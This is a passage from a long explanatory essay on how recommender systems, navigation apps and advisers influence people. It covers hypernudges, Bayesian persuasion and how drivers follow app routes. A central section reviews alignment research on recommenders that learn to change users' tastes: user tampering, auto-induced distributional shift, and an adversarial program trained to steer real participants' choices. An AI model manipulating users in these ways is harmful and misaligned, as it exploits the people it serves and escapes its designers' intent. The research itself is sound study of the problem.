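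These are differences of degree. An app with 200 users and a published ranking rule is more like the librarian's table than like Facebook.

### Mills on what is new in a hypernudge

Mills accepts much of Yeung's concern but thinks she never made clear how a hypernudge differs from an ordinary nudge. He argues that personalisation can't be the difference, because it doesn't require sophisticated technology. One programme, for example, sent American students automated texts reminding them to apply for financial aid, and varied the wording only by how far each student had got with the form. Mills also questions Yeung's emphasis on hidden influence. She relies on the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark", but Mills cites several experiments in which nudges still worked after researchers had disclosed them, though he knew of no such test for hypernudges when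 he wrote. He even doubts that a speed hump is a nudge, because ignoring one can have bad consequences.

Mills defines hypernudges as systems of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. He says they are distinctive because they "follow" people. A driver who has crossed a speed hump is done with it, but one who ignores a navigation app keeps getting instructions until she complies or switches it off. Mills calls the effort of these repeated refusals the "burden of avoidance".

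A suggestion that is easy to refuse once may be hard to refuse indefinitely. If a viewer has an independent 5% chance of accepting each invitation to watch another video, she has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of declining 20 in a row. She will therefore accept at least one nearly two times in three, though she could easily have refused any of them. Applying Saghai's test of easy resistance to one invitation at a time would miss this cumulative effect.

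Mills identifies two further burdens. First, users struggle to understand the system. Letting them adjust its weights would help only a little, because the company would still decide what the variables mean and which ones users may change. Second, users have to put up with the company's experiments. TikTok, for example, periodically shows users videos they may not like in order to learn more about them.

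This definition is easier to apply than Yeung's, but it leaves out whose goal the nudges serve. It covers both an app that keeps redirecting a driver to her own destination and a feed that keeps offering videos to someone who meant to go to bed.

Language models make such systems easier to build. *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) describes software that adapts nudges about saving energy to each user. The software classified participants by traits such as how much attention they had to spare, and gave a simpler display to those who had little. Participants rated the quality of the nudges at 4.73 out of 5, but people might also rate skilful steering highly. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI should ask questions that help people reach their own judgements, rather than act as a choice architect. Users of such an AI would have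 fewer recommendations to refuse, but its developer would still influence which questions it asked.

### What would count against the view

The view is almost impossible to refute in its broadest form, because if setting the order of a list is power whatever the result, then every list is an exercise of power. More specific claims, such as that the order affects what people choose, can turn out to be false. If researchers shuffled the options at random and people still chose the same things, whoever set the order would have had little power over those choices. Shuffling seems unlikely to change the choice of someone buying a train ticket to a town she has already picked, but much more likely to change what someone chooses from a feed.

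Yeung's answer to Goldman would be wrong if people soon left a service whose ranking had quietly got worse by their own standards. The charge of domination would not apply to a company, however large, if outsiders could inspect, contest and reverse its rankings.

Rerouting may be the easiest case to settle. Testers could ignore a navigation app's instructions on thousands of trips and compare each new route with the fastest one from that point, using an independent source of travel times. If the delays that remained after allowing for tolls and other things drivers care about were small and unrelated to the operator's interests, such as the location of its advertisers, the defender's reading would be right for that app.

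## The view that control begins when a system learns to change its users

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, ask whether a system's training rewards it for changing its users. If it does, the system may learn to steer them even though nobody at the company planned it, and an investigator could read all the designers' emails without finding an instruction to manipulate anyone. Defenders of free refusal ask instead whether a user can say no, and their critics ask who arranged her options.

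*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) traces this worry to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the paper, Russell warned in 2019 that a recommender system built to maximise long-term reward might choose items partly because they would change a user's interests and beliefs.

### One round and ten rounds

Predicting the next click and maximising clicks over many rounds sound like similar tasks, but they can call for opposite recommendations. Suppose a feed shows a user one item per round, either calm or outrageous. She clicks on calm items 60% of the time, however many she has seen. She clicks on the first outrage item 50% of the time, and each one she sees raises that chance by 10 percentage points, up to a limit of 90%. These are the expected numbers of clicks:

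| Rounds | Only calm items | Only outrage items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A system that always picks the item the user is more likely to click shows her calm items. A system that maximises clicks over ten rounds shows her outrage from the start, because outrage items get more clicks from the third round onwards. The user, the items and the company's measure are the same in both cases. An engineer who extended the calculation to ten rounds may have hoped to stop the feed from favouring easy clicks. No one chose to steer her, but she ends up clicking on nine outrage items in ten, and her record now looks like that of someone who loves outrage.

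The usual method for the longer calculation is reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to show, towards a higher total. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward in one round. If γ is 0, only the present click counts. In the example, outrage starts 10 points behind and gains 10 points in each of rounds two to five. If the rounds go on indefinitely, outrage wins when γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.52. Someone who sets γ to 0.9 for ordinary engineering reasons makes the system favor outrage without knowing it.

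Both systems observe the user's clicks and adjust to them. But the one-round system can get more clicks only by fitting the feed to her tastes, while the ten-round system can also get them by changing her tastes. The alignment researchers hold that control begins here, when changing her tastes becomes a way to get more clicks.

A short horizon doesn't fully protect her. Recommender systems sometimes show items at random to learn more about a user. If the one-round system happens to show her two outrage items, her chance of clicking the next one is 70%, and from then on the system will keep showing her outrage items. She ends up with the same feed, although the system's calculation covered only the next click.

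### Making users easier to predict

A system whose only task is to predict its users can also do better by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions get better, or because its users become easier to predict. The paper calls this change in users auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes.

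Such a shift can be welcome. If an alarm warns drivers of a collision and they brake, the predicted crash doesn't happen, as intended. In news recommendation, however, Krueger and his co-authors regard changing the readers as a form of cheating, because the designers wanted better predictions of the readers they already had.

The paper distinguishes between whether an incentive exists and whether it affects what a system learns. An incentive exists if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and it is hidden if the system learns as though it were absent. In the calm and outrage example, showing outrage would raise the ten-round total whichever system is running, but the one-round system does not learn from that total.

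Krueger and colleagues tested whether a change in the training method could reveal a hidden incentive while the score stayed the same. They built two very small problems, which they call unit tests. In one, a program predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A program fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now to get easier ones later.

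The other unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The experimenters set γ to 0, so the program should never cooperate. Cooperation works like showing outrage, which also loses something in the first round and gains it back later.

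Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed. Each program still learned in the same short-sighted way, but one that happened to cooperate tended to score well at the moment of selection, so its behavior spread. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, also failed in 10 of 30 runs without this selection, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

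Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. Each version might be designed only to get the next click. If a quirk in one version's settings made it show slightly more outrage, its users would click more by the end of the month, and the company would adopt it. The scoring formula that X published also covers only the short term, since it adds up predicted responses to a single post. But a company that chose the weights in such a formula by seeing which ones kept people coming back would still be selecting for long-run effects.

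Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With selection among 20 copies, the system's accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated.

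The paper stresses that the users in this simulation drifted because the programmers wrote a rule that made them drift. The finding is that selection increased the drift, but only if the mix of users changed faster than their interests did, and only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

The paper tests a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every step. In the calm and outrage example, a different version of the feed would take over the user after each click, so if one version showed her outrage, the next would get the higher click rate. Swapping brought failures in the unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it did not work in the simulated news recommender. The paper also distinguishes a system with no incentive to change people from one with an incentive to keep them as they are.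 It argues that the former is usually preferable, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans define the problem more precisely with a causal diagram, in which arrows connect the system's recommendations, the user's recorded behaviour, her preferences and the reward. Along one path, a recommendation leads to a click, which leads to a reward, as the designers intended. Along another, a recommendation changes the user's preferences, which lead to different clicks and rewards later.

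The software never observes those preferences directly. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records for the two are identical, but an article about national politics will probably appeal only to Alice.

The paper gives two definitions. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence a user's later preferences and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A system *exploits* user tampering if there is some situation s in which

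π(s) ≠ π′(s)

where π is the policy that the system actually learned, and π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

In that other world, the chance of a click on outrage stays at 50%. Ten rounds of outrage then yield 5.0 expected clicks, compared with 6.0 for calm, so ten-round training produces a policy that opens with a calm item. In the actual world, it produces one that opens with outrage. Because the two policies differ, the ten-round system exploits user tampering under the definition. The one-round system opens with a calm item in both worlds, and in both it follows the rule of showing whatever she is more likely to click on now. If random showings later push it towards outrage, it is still following that rule, so this isn't tampering under the definition, although her tastes have changed just as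 much.

The definition doesn't mention intention or harm, so it would also cover a music app that played a listener difficult jazz because people who get used to it listen for longer. Distinguishing that app from the outrage feed requires an account of which changes a person would accept, which the definition doesn't include. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, since no company can retrain its system on real people whose tastes never respond to what they see.

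In their own simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system to make 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. They also included a polarising effect, loosely based on social media research, in which seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

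With a left-wing user, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when the user was more willing to click on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to change the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't shift. It used the same strategy on simulated users that were not in its training.

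The polarising strategy earned about the same rewards as a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, yet repeated training still led to it. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a reason for more concern, because the system settled on tampering even though a harmless policy was about as good. The similar rewards also suggest that a company might be able to forbid such a strategy without losing much, if it could detect it. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their setting is far simpler than a real platform and reveals little about how tampering would look on one.

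One possible solution is to model the user's initial preferences and reward the system for recommendations that would have satisfied them. The system would then get no extra reward for changing her preferences. But if she later became interested in politics for her own reasons, it would still show her almost no political content.

Designers could also deliberately reward a system for changing its users. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated systems that earned rewards for polarising or depolarising their users. Sparr presents this as a possible future misuse and does not claim that anyone does it now.

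### A trained adversary and real people

How easily simulated users can be steered depends on how they are programmed. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested steering software on real people. They first recorded people's choices in simple games under normal conditions and trained a neural network to predict each next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards a chosen target. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

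In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. The adversary had to make people prefer one square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each. The researchers trained the predictive network on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

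The adversary achieved this mainly through timing. It assigned rewards to the target square when the participant was likely to choose that square, and to the other square when the participant was unlikely to choose it, so most of the other square's rewards went unseen. Participants could press either square at any time, and both squares had the same number of rewards over the whole game.

In the second game, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the person playing. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

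In the third game, which was about trust, a participant received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible and played 209 people. It repaid generously in the early rounds to build trust, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Another version was designed to equalise the earnings and played 155 people. The gap in earnings was smaller than with the random partner.

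In the game with the squares, the adversary had a target, observed each choice and corrected for departures, so this was control in the full sense, even though nobody restricted the participants' choices. In the game with the symbols, the adversary didn't observe choices or correct for them, so it influenced people without controlling them. These results are the best evidence here that learned steering works on humans. But the researchers chose the adversary's target, so the experiments don't show that a system trained for engagement would start steering people unprompted. They also concern choices within a short game, which may not change a person's tastes.

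People also differ in how far such software can move them. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, analysed behaviour in the same two kinds of task, choosing between options and holding back a response. It classed 36% of participants as resistant and found that people's ordinary behaviour beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. The paper proposes an audit that would fit a small model to each user's activity log and flag unusual drift. The reward schedules in the study came from adversaries built to manipulate, so it is not yet known whether the audit could detect the weaker and messier effects of a commercial feed.

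### How far ahead deployed systems look

In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), engineers at the image-saving service Pinterest, wrote that large recommender systems commonly learn from immediate feedback, and that deployment of reinforcement learning at this scale "remains scarce". Deployment is difficult because the system must choose among hundreds of millions of items and replacing an existing pipeline is expensive and risky.

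They then reported a live test of their own reinforcement learning system on a video platform, where it increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. The system looked ahead only to the end of a session. It trained on simulated sessions in which the user's recent responses changed but the summary of her general interests did not, so it could not learn how to reshape those interests over months.

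Other companies and later projects have used longer horizons. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, a 2025 paper, describes tests at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The paper reports that a reinforcement learning system chose live streams for more than 20 million people from July to October 2024, and total revenue rose by 38.64%. On the company's short-video feed, watch time rose by only 0.131% and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by only 0.021%.

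Pinterest has also tested ranking for return visits. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a two-month trial with about 12 million people in each group increased clicks on previously saved items by 0.95% to 1.42%.

A system can also optimise for longer-term results without reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Pinterest now uses in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. The engineers looked for behaviour within a session that predicted whether occasional users would become regular ones. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth were good signs. After the engineers adjusted for how much a person had seen, quick browsing across many subjects was a bad sign. They then trained the ranking models to favour items that lead to the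 promising behaviour later in the session.

By 2026 at least one large platform was training its main recommendations on what users do after the next click. This doesn't show that the platform changes what people want, because clicks, watch time and return visits could all rise if the system became better at finding things people already liked. Training on later behaviour can make a feed more useful as well as more manipulative. Wang and colleagues, for example, penalise items that users open and abandon within about a second, which a system trained to maximise clicks would have counted as successes.

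### Whether tastes move far enough

A sceptic can grant the arithmetic of the calm and outrage example and reject its numbers. Ten percentage points per showing is an enormous effect. More generally, if outrage starts d points behind and gains g points with each showing, the two kinds of item tie after

n = 1 + 2d/g

rounds, as long as outrage stays below its limit. With d at 10 and g at 10, n is 3. If each showing adds only one point, n is 21, which a person can scroll through in a few minutes. Slow change alone therefore doesn't rescue the sceptic.

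The system would have no reason to show outrage if the chance of a click on it were capped at 60%, because outrage would then never get more total clicks than calm items. It would also help if people's tastes recovered quickly. Suppose each showing of outrage raises the chance of a click by one percentage point, and the effect wears off overnight. A user who sees 20 items a day would then get calm ones, because outrage needs more than 21 rounds in a day to get more total clicks.

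*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the idea that preferences can recover. It models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their existing preferences, and it draws on a psychological theory that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. It also cites surveys suggesting that users choose strategically what to consume. But it notes earlier findings that people follow recommendations closely even when they are random, and it treats unwanted preference changes as a real problem.

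The example ignores the possibility that users will leave. If each outrage item carried a 6% chance that the user would quit for good before the next round, ten rounds of outrage would yield slightly under 6.0 clicks, and calm items would again get more. A system that looked far enough ahead, rather than only at the next click, would count those losses. That would protect people from feeds that drive them away, but not from feeds they come to like.

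The other sceptical argument is that real systems are too short-sighted to find such strategies. This argument was stronger when nearly all large recommenders trained on immediate feedback. Pinterest's recent systems weaken it, and the unit tests suggest that selection among short-sighted systems can also have long-run effects. Still, the effect of a strategy that takes months to work is hard to detect among everything else that affects a person's behaviour, and the live tests described here ran for two to four months at most.

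A lasting change in behaviour doesn't show whether people's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender learning from what people did during the campaign and rearranging their feeds, rather than to persuasion alone or to novelty. It suggests that such interventions can uncover preferences the system had not detected.

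The rise from 50% to 90% in the calm and outrage example is ambiguous in the same way. A company with only click records could not tell whether its feed had made a user fond of outrage or had gradually found the outrage she already liked. The randomised comparison of feeds that would help to test Lukes's view could distinguish these explanations if it ran for some months and ended with everyone choosing from the same unpersonalised list. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that such evidence is hard to get because platforms restrict what researchers can do and experiments on real users usually cover short periods. Simulations can run for any length of time, but their results depend on the programmers' assumptions about people.

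## How far advice can move people who are free to ignore it

Economists have calculated how far an adviser could sway someone whose tastes never change, who knows exactly how the advice is produced and who can refuse it without penalty. In a review of this research, Kamenica (2019) describes persuasion as a third way to influence behaviour, besides changing people's incentives and making an action easier. The adviser chooses what the person learns about the available options, but doesn't change the options or their consequences.

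The basic theory comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011). "Bayesian" means that the person receiving the advice revises her beliefs by the rules of probability.

### The highway example

Every morning a driver chooses between a highway and a side road. The highway is clear on 40% of mornings and jammed on 60%. She wants the highway only when it is clear, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The operator of her navigation app knows whether the highway is clear. Petrol stations along it pay the operator for each driver who passes, so the operator wants her to take it every day.

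Without a navigation app, a driver always takes the side road, which is the right choice on 60% of mornings. An honest app would send her to the highway on the other 40%, so she would always take the right route.

The operator can do better for itself. Suppose the app recommends the highway on every clear morning and also on a fraction q of the jammed ones. When she sees that recommendation, the probability that the highway is clear is

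P(clear | highway recommended) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

She does best to follow the recommendation only if this is at least one half. Economists call this condition the obedience constraint, which means that a person who knows how the software chooses its recommendations must still do best by following them. Here it requires 0.4 ≥ 0.6q, so q can be at most 2/3. She will also take the side road when the app recommends it, because the app never does so on a clear morning.

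When q is 2/3, the app recommends the highway on 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80% of mornings. She always follows the advice, so she hits a jam on half of her highway trips. She takes the right route on 60% of mornings, which are the 40% when the highway is clear and the 20% when the app sends her away from a jam.

| | Mornings on the highway | Mornings when she is right |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 0% | 60% |
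| Honest app | 40% | 100% |
| Biased app, and she knows its policy | 80% | 60% |
| Biased app that she believes is honest | 100% | 40% |

The biased app whose policy the driver knows has an M of 0.8 on Dahl's measure, although she could refuse every recommendation without penalty. Her freedom to refuse limits the operator, which can't get her onto the highway every morning or leave her worse off than she would be with no app. But the operator keeps the whole benefit of its information. People who think the freedom to refuse is enough will point out that she does no worse than a driver with no app, while critics will object that she does worse than a driver with an honest one.

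Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example is a prosecutor who chooses which tests and witnesses to use and must report the results in full. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can design an investigation that leads her to convict 60% of the time, even though she knows its purpose. In both examples, the adviser gets the desired decision with twice the starting probability.

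Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a sender can achieve with maps, reasons or partial evidence, it can also achieve with a plain recommendation that the receiver always follows. A chatbot's eloquent explanation would therefore give its developer no extra power over a perfectly rational user, though it might give some over a real user.

At q = 2/3, the two roads are equally good, so the driver in the example has no reason to prefer following the recommendation. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she follows it anyway. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the sender's payoff usually doesn't depend on this assumption. The operator could lower q to 0.65, which gives her a slight reason to follow, and she would still take the highway on 79% of mornings.

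She is harder to move if she needs more certainty. If she takes the highway only when the probability of it being clear is at least t, the operator can get her to take it on at most 0.4/t of mornings, as long as t is above 0.4. A driver with a flight to catch might require 80%, which would lower the limit to half of all mornings.

### A driver who does not know the policy

If the driver believes the app is honest, the operator can recommend the highway every morning and she will take it. She will be right only 40% of the time, which is worse than having no app. So her protection depended on knowing the operator's policy as well as on being free to refuse.

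If she commuted daily, she would soon find out that the app was not honest. An honest app would never send her into a jam, and the chance that the highway is clear on all of her first five trips is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A person who asks a chatbot about a job offer can't test its advice repeatedly in this way.

People can also miss out on good advice when they are unsure what the adviser wants. Ballyk models a sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants, but the receiver doesn't know this. The sender's best recommendations are the most helpful ones the receiver is willing to follow, so distrust can rule out better advice.

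Even a driver who knows the policy may lose if she misjudges what it implies. According to *Inform and Persuade* (Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh, 2026), partial information can leave people with moderately distorted perception worse off than no information, although full disclosure is still the best policy for them.

### An operator that cannot bind itself

The calculation also assumes that the operator keeps to its policy. When the highway is jammed and the policy calls for recommending the side road, the operator would earn more by recommending the highway. If nothing prevents it from doing so, the driver will expect a highway recommendation every morning, whatever the traffic. She then learns nothing from the recommendation and takes the side road. She is still right 60% of the time, but the share of mornings she takes the highway falls from 80% to zero.

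Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such messages can still carry some information when the sender's and receiver's interests partly agree. The sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that these outcomes exist, but the theorem stands.

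Suppose a delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The driver wants to allow exactly enough extra time, and the operator wants her to allow six minutes more. Exact figures wouldn't be credible, because the operator would inflate them. But the app can credibly label delays under 18 minutes "short" and the rest "long." The driver then allows 9 minutes or 39, the middle of each range. When the delay is exactly 18 minutes, the operator would like her to allow 24, which is halfway between 9 and 39, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. If the operator wanted her to allow 15 or more minutes beyond what she needed, no message would be credible.

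Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several things that can bind a sender in practice, including legal duties to disclose, reputation and the public registration of medical trials. They also prove that a sender who can't bind itself never gains more than one who can. So 80% is the most that any operator could get from this driver, as long as she draws the right conclusions from what she knows.

A recommender system applies one rule to millions of people, which could commit its operator to that rule if outsiders could see it and any changes to it. Publishing the rule would protect the driver from the worst case in the table, but it could also make a biased app more persuasive by giving the operator the credibility it lacks under cheap talk.

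Committing to only part of the process may not give a sender the full benefit of commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who publicly commits to one test, then privately runs more and reports only the results it likes. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender would gain by hiding results, the sender can't do as well as with full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds other conditions under which the sender still does as well as with full commitment, because the receiver allows for the selection.

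### Rival apps

Suppose the driver checks two biased apps, each of which independently recommends the highway in two thirds of jams. If either recommends the side road, she knows the highway is jammed, because neither does so on a clear morning. Both recommend the highway in 4/9 of jams. She now drives it on 67% of mornings and is right on 73%, so the second app helps her even though both operators want the same thing.

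But the operators can respond by having each app recommend the highway in about 82% of jams. Both apps then recommend it in two thirds of jams, and the driver is again right 60% of the time. A single honest rival app would prevent this, because the driver could follow it and ignore the other two.

### Many drivers at once

When an app recommends routes to a whole city, each driver's best route depends on what the other drivers do. In a correlated equilibrium, each person gets a private recommendation and does best by following it, as long as everyone else follows theirs.

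*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites a result for traffic with so many drivers that no single one affects it. In that case, the correlated equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria, the patterns of traffic in which nobody could gain by changing route. So if drivers already know the conditions and follow advice only when it suits them, recommendations can't improve on what they would do anyway, because a driver sent to a slower road would switch.

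An operator that knows more than the drivers can do better. Suppose the side road always takes 30 minutes. On half of mornings, the highway is clear and takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers on it. On the other half, an accident makes it take 60 + 20x minutes. Without an app, everyone takes the side road. If an honest app tells everyone when the highway is clear, they all take it on those mornings and the trip still takes 30 minutes, so full honesty saves no one any time.

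Now suppose that on clear mornings the app recommends the highway to a random half of the drivers and the side road to the rest. After an accident, it recommends the side road to everyone. On a clear morning, a driver sent to the side road could save 10 minutes by taking the highway, which takes 20, but she can't tell that the morning is clear. When the app recommends the side road to her, the probability of an accident is 2/3, so the highway would take her about 47 minutes on average. She does better to follow the recommendation and take the side road, which takes 30. Everyone's average journey falls from 30 minutes to 27.5.

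*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) studies this kind of problem in general and looks for the policy that makes traffic flow best while satisfying the obedience constraint. In *For the ‘Greater Good’*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) likewise propose withholding some information to raise a group's welfare.

This app hides the truth from half the drivers on clear mornings, just as the biased app hides jams, but here the drivers benefit. Each driver would have reason to accept the policy in advance, even though she would sometimes want to break it. An adviser that hides information is therefore not necessarily working against people.

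The policy also depends on what drivers believe. A driver who thinks the highway is clear on 90% of mornings would expect to save almost three minutes by ignoring the recommendation to take the side road. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) examines how to keep recommendations worth following when drivers' beliefs differ.

### What people do in persuasion games

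Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested a game much like the highway example on 70 people. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender set how often each colour would produce each message, and the receiver saw these settings. In theory, the sender should always report a red ball as red and report a blue one as red half the time. Receivers should then guess red two thirds of the time.

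Real receivers were less consistent. When the settings and the message together made red more likely than not, they guessed red 57% of the time, and when red was less likely, they guessed it 11% of the time. Perfect reasoning would give 100% and 0%. Fréchette and his co-authors also describe two other experiments in which receivers made the choice the sender wanted only about half the time when the odds were exactly even. With such receivers, a sender did best by hiding some of the truth, but less than the theory recommends.

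A driver can benefit from this kind of caution. If the operator knows she will refuse the highway unless it is at least 70% likely to be clear, it can get her to take it on at most 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of mornings. At that maximum, she chooses the right road on 83% of all mornings. Turning down a 60% chance of a clear highway is a mistake on any single morning, but when the operator expects her to do so, it has to share the benefit of its information with her.

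In the earlier cheap talk experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review, where nothing binds the sender, senders were often more truthful than theory predicts and receivers too trusting. So the operator that should have no influence under cheap talk would probably have some in practice. Verification also mattered more than theory predicts. When senders could fully bind themselves, it should have made no difference whether they could misreport the colour or only hide it, but much more information got through when they couldn't misreport. In the version published in 2022, Fréchette and colleagues attribute this gap to "commitment blindness" in some senders, who revealed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't.

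*Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) was, to Ziegler's knowledge, the first test of the obedience constraint, which says that people follow a recommendation only when doing so is in their interest. In the first experiment, a computer advised 432 people, in pairs, on whether to invest. It always recommended investing when conditions were good, and sometimes when they were bad. Participants knew how often it did this. When following was in their interest, they followed between 78% and 90% of recommendations. When the computer recommended bad investments so often that two people who always followed would lose money on average, they still followed 66%. Compliance fell, as the constraint predicts, but many people kept following advice that a careful reasoner would have partly ignored.

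A second experiment, with 360 people, replaced the computer with human senders and paid them for each investment. The median sender chose the policy closest to the limit of what receivers had reason to follow, as the theory predicts for a selfish adviser. Receivers in the first experiment followed private recommendations less often than public ones. Those who privately received bad advice while their partner was told not to invest became less willing to invest afterwards. This could be a problem for navigation apps, which have to send drivers on different routes to spread the traffic.

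*An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) tested route advice that satisfied the obedience constraint. In theory, this advice would reduce total travel costs by about 13% compared with giving no advice. Each of 33 students made 100 choices among three routes while software simulated the other drivers, and the students followed about 87% of the recommendations. But the experimenters had told them to follow the advice more often when earlier participants had rated it higher, and paid them partly for choosing as those participants had. The study shows that people can follow such advice consistently under these conditions, but not how often drivers would follow it for their own reasons.

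## Navigation apps: whether drivers follow, and what it adds up to

Most drivers say they usually follow the routes their navigation apps suggest. In a University of Florida survey (2021), 46% of smartphone users said they follow the suggested route on 80 to 99% of trips, and another 25% said they always follow it. Drivers use the apps more for first trips to a place (78%) and infrequent trips (74%) than for the regular commute (46%).

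Recordings of actual trips show drivers following recommendations less closely. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, studied 17 drivers, most of them in the Philippines and Japan. Dashboard cameras filmed the trips, and the drivers recorded their phone screens. Drivers set out on a route that the software recommended on 37 of 65 trips (57%). They did so on 22 of the 34 occasional trips but only 15 of the 31 commutes. They stayed on the recommended route throughout only 12 trips, and left it a total of 153 times on the other 53.

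Some of these departures had nothing to do with distrust, such as looking for another parking space when the first was full. But drivers often knew or saw something the software had missed. One man ignored a turn because the traffic on the new road looked as bad as the traffic he was in. A professor in Hakodate refused a narrow shortcut he thought dangerous in the dark. Apps also directed people into gated communities with restricted access. Habit also mattered. One driver said he would give up his usual route to save ten minutes, but not two to five. People in the Florida survey wanted to save three to five minutes before they would accept a different route.

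Samson and Sumi compared the length of each trip with the app's estimate for the recommended route. Trips where the driver left that route at least once took 3.1 minutes longer than estimated on average, though none of the drivers thought they had taken longer. Most of the extra time came from eight trips with many departures from the route, which took almost 15 minutes longer, while the other 45 took about one minute longer. Because the trips varied so much, the standard error of the average is about 1.7 minutes, so the true average delay could be close to zero. The app's estimates may also have been too low.

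Drivers can follow an app's directions often without the app having much influence on them. On short commutes, one participant in Winnipeg expects the app to recommend her regular route and opens it to see when she will arrive. She follows its suggestion, but on Dahl's measure its power over her route is zero, because she would have driven that way anyway. The app has far more influence on a first visit to a town, where the driver has no usual route. Most participants said they followed the directions completely on such trips.

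### Simulated traffic in three Italian cities

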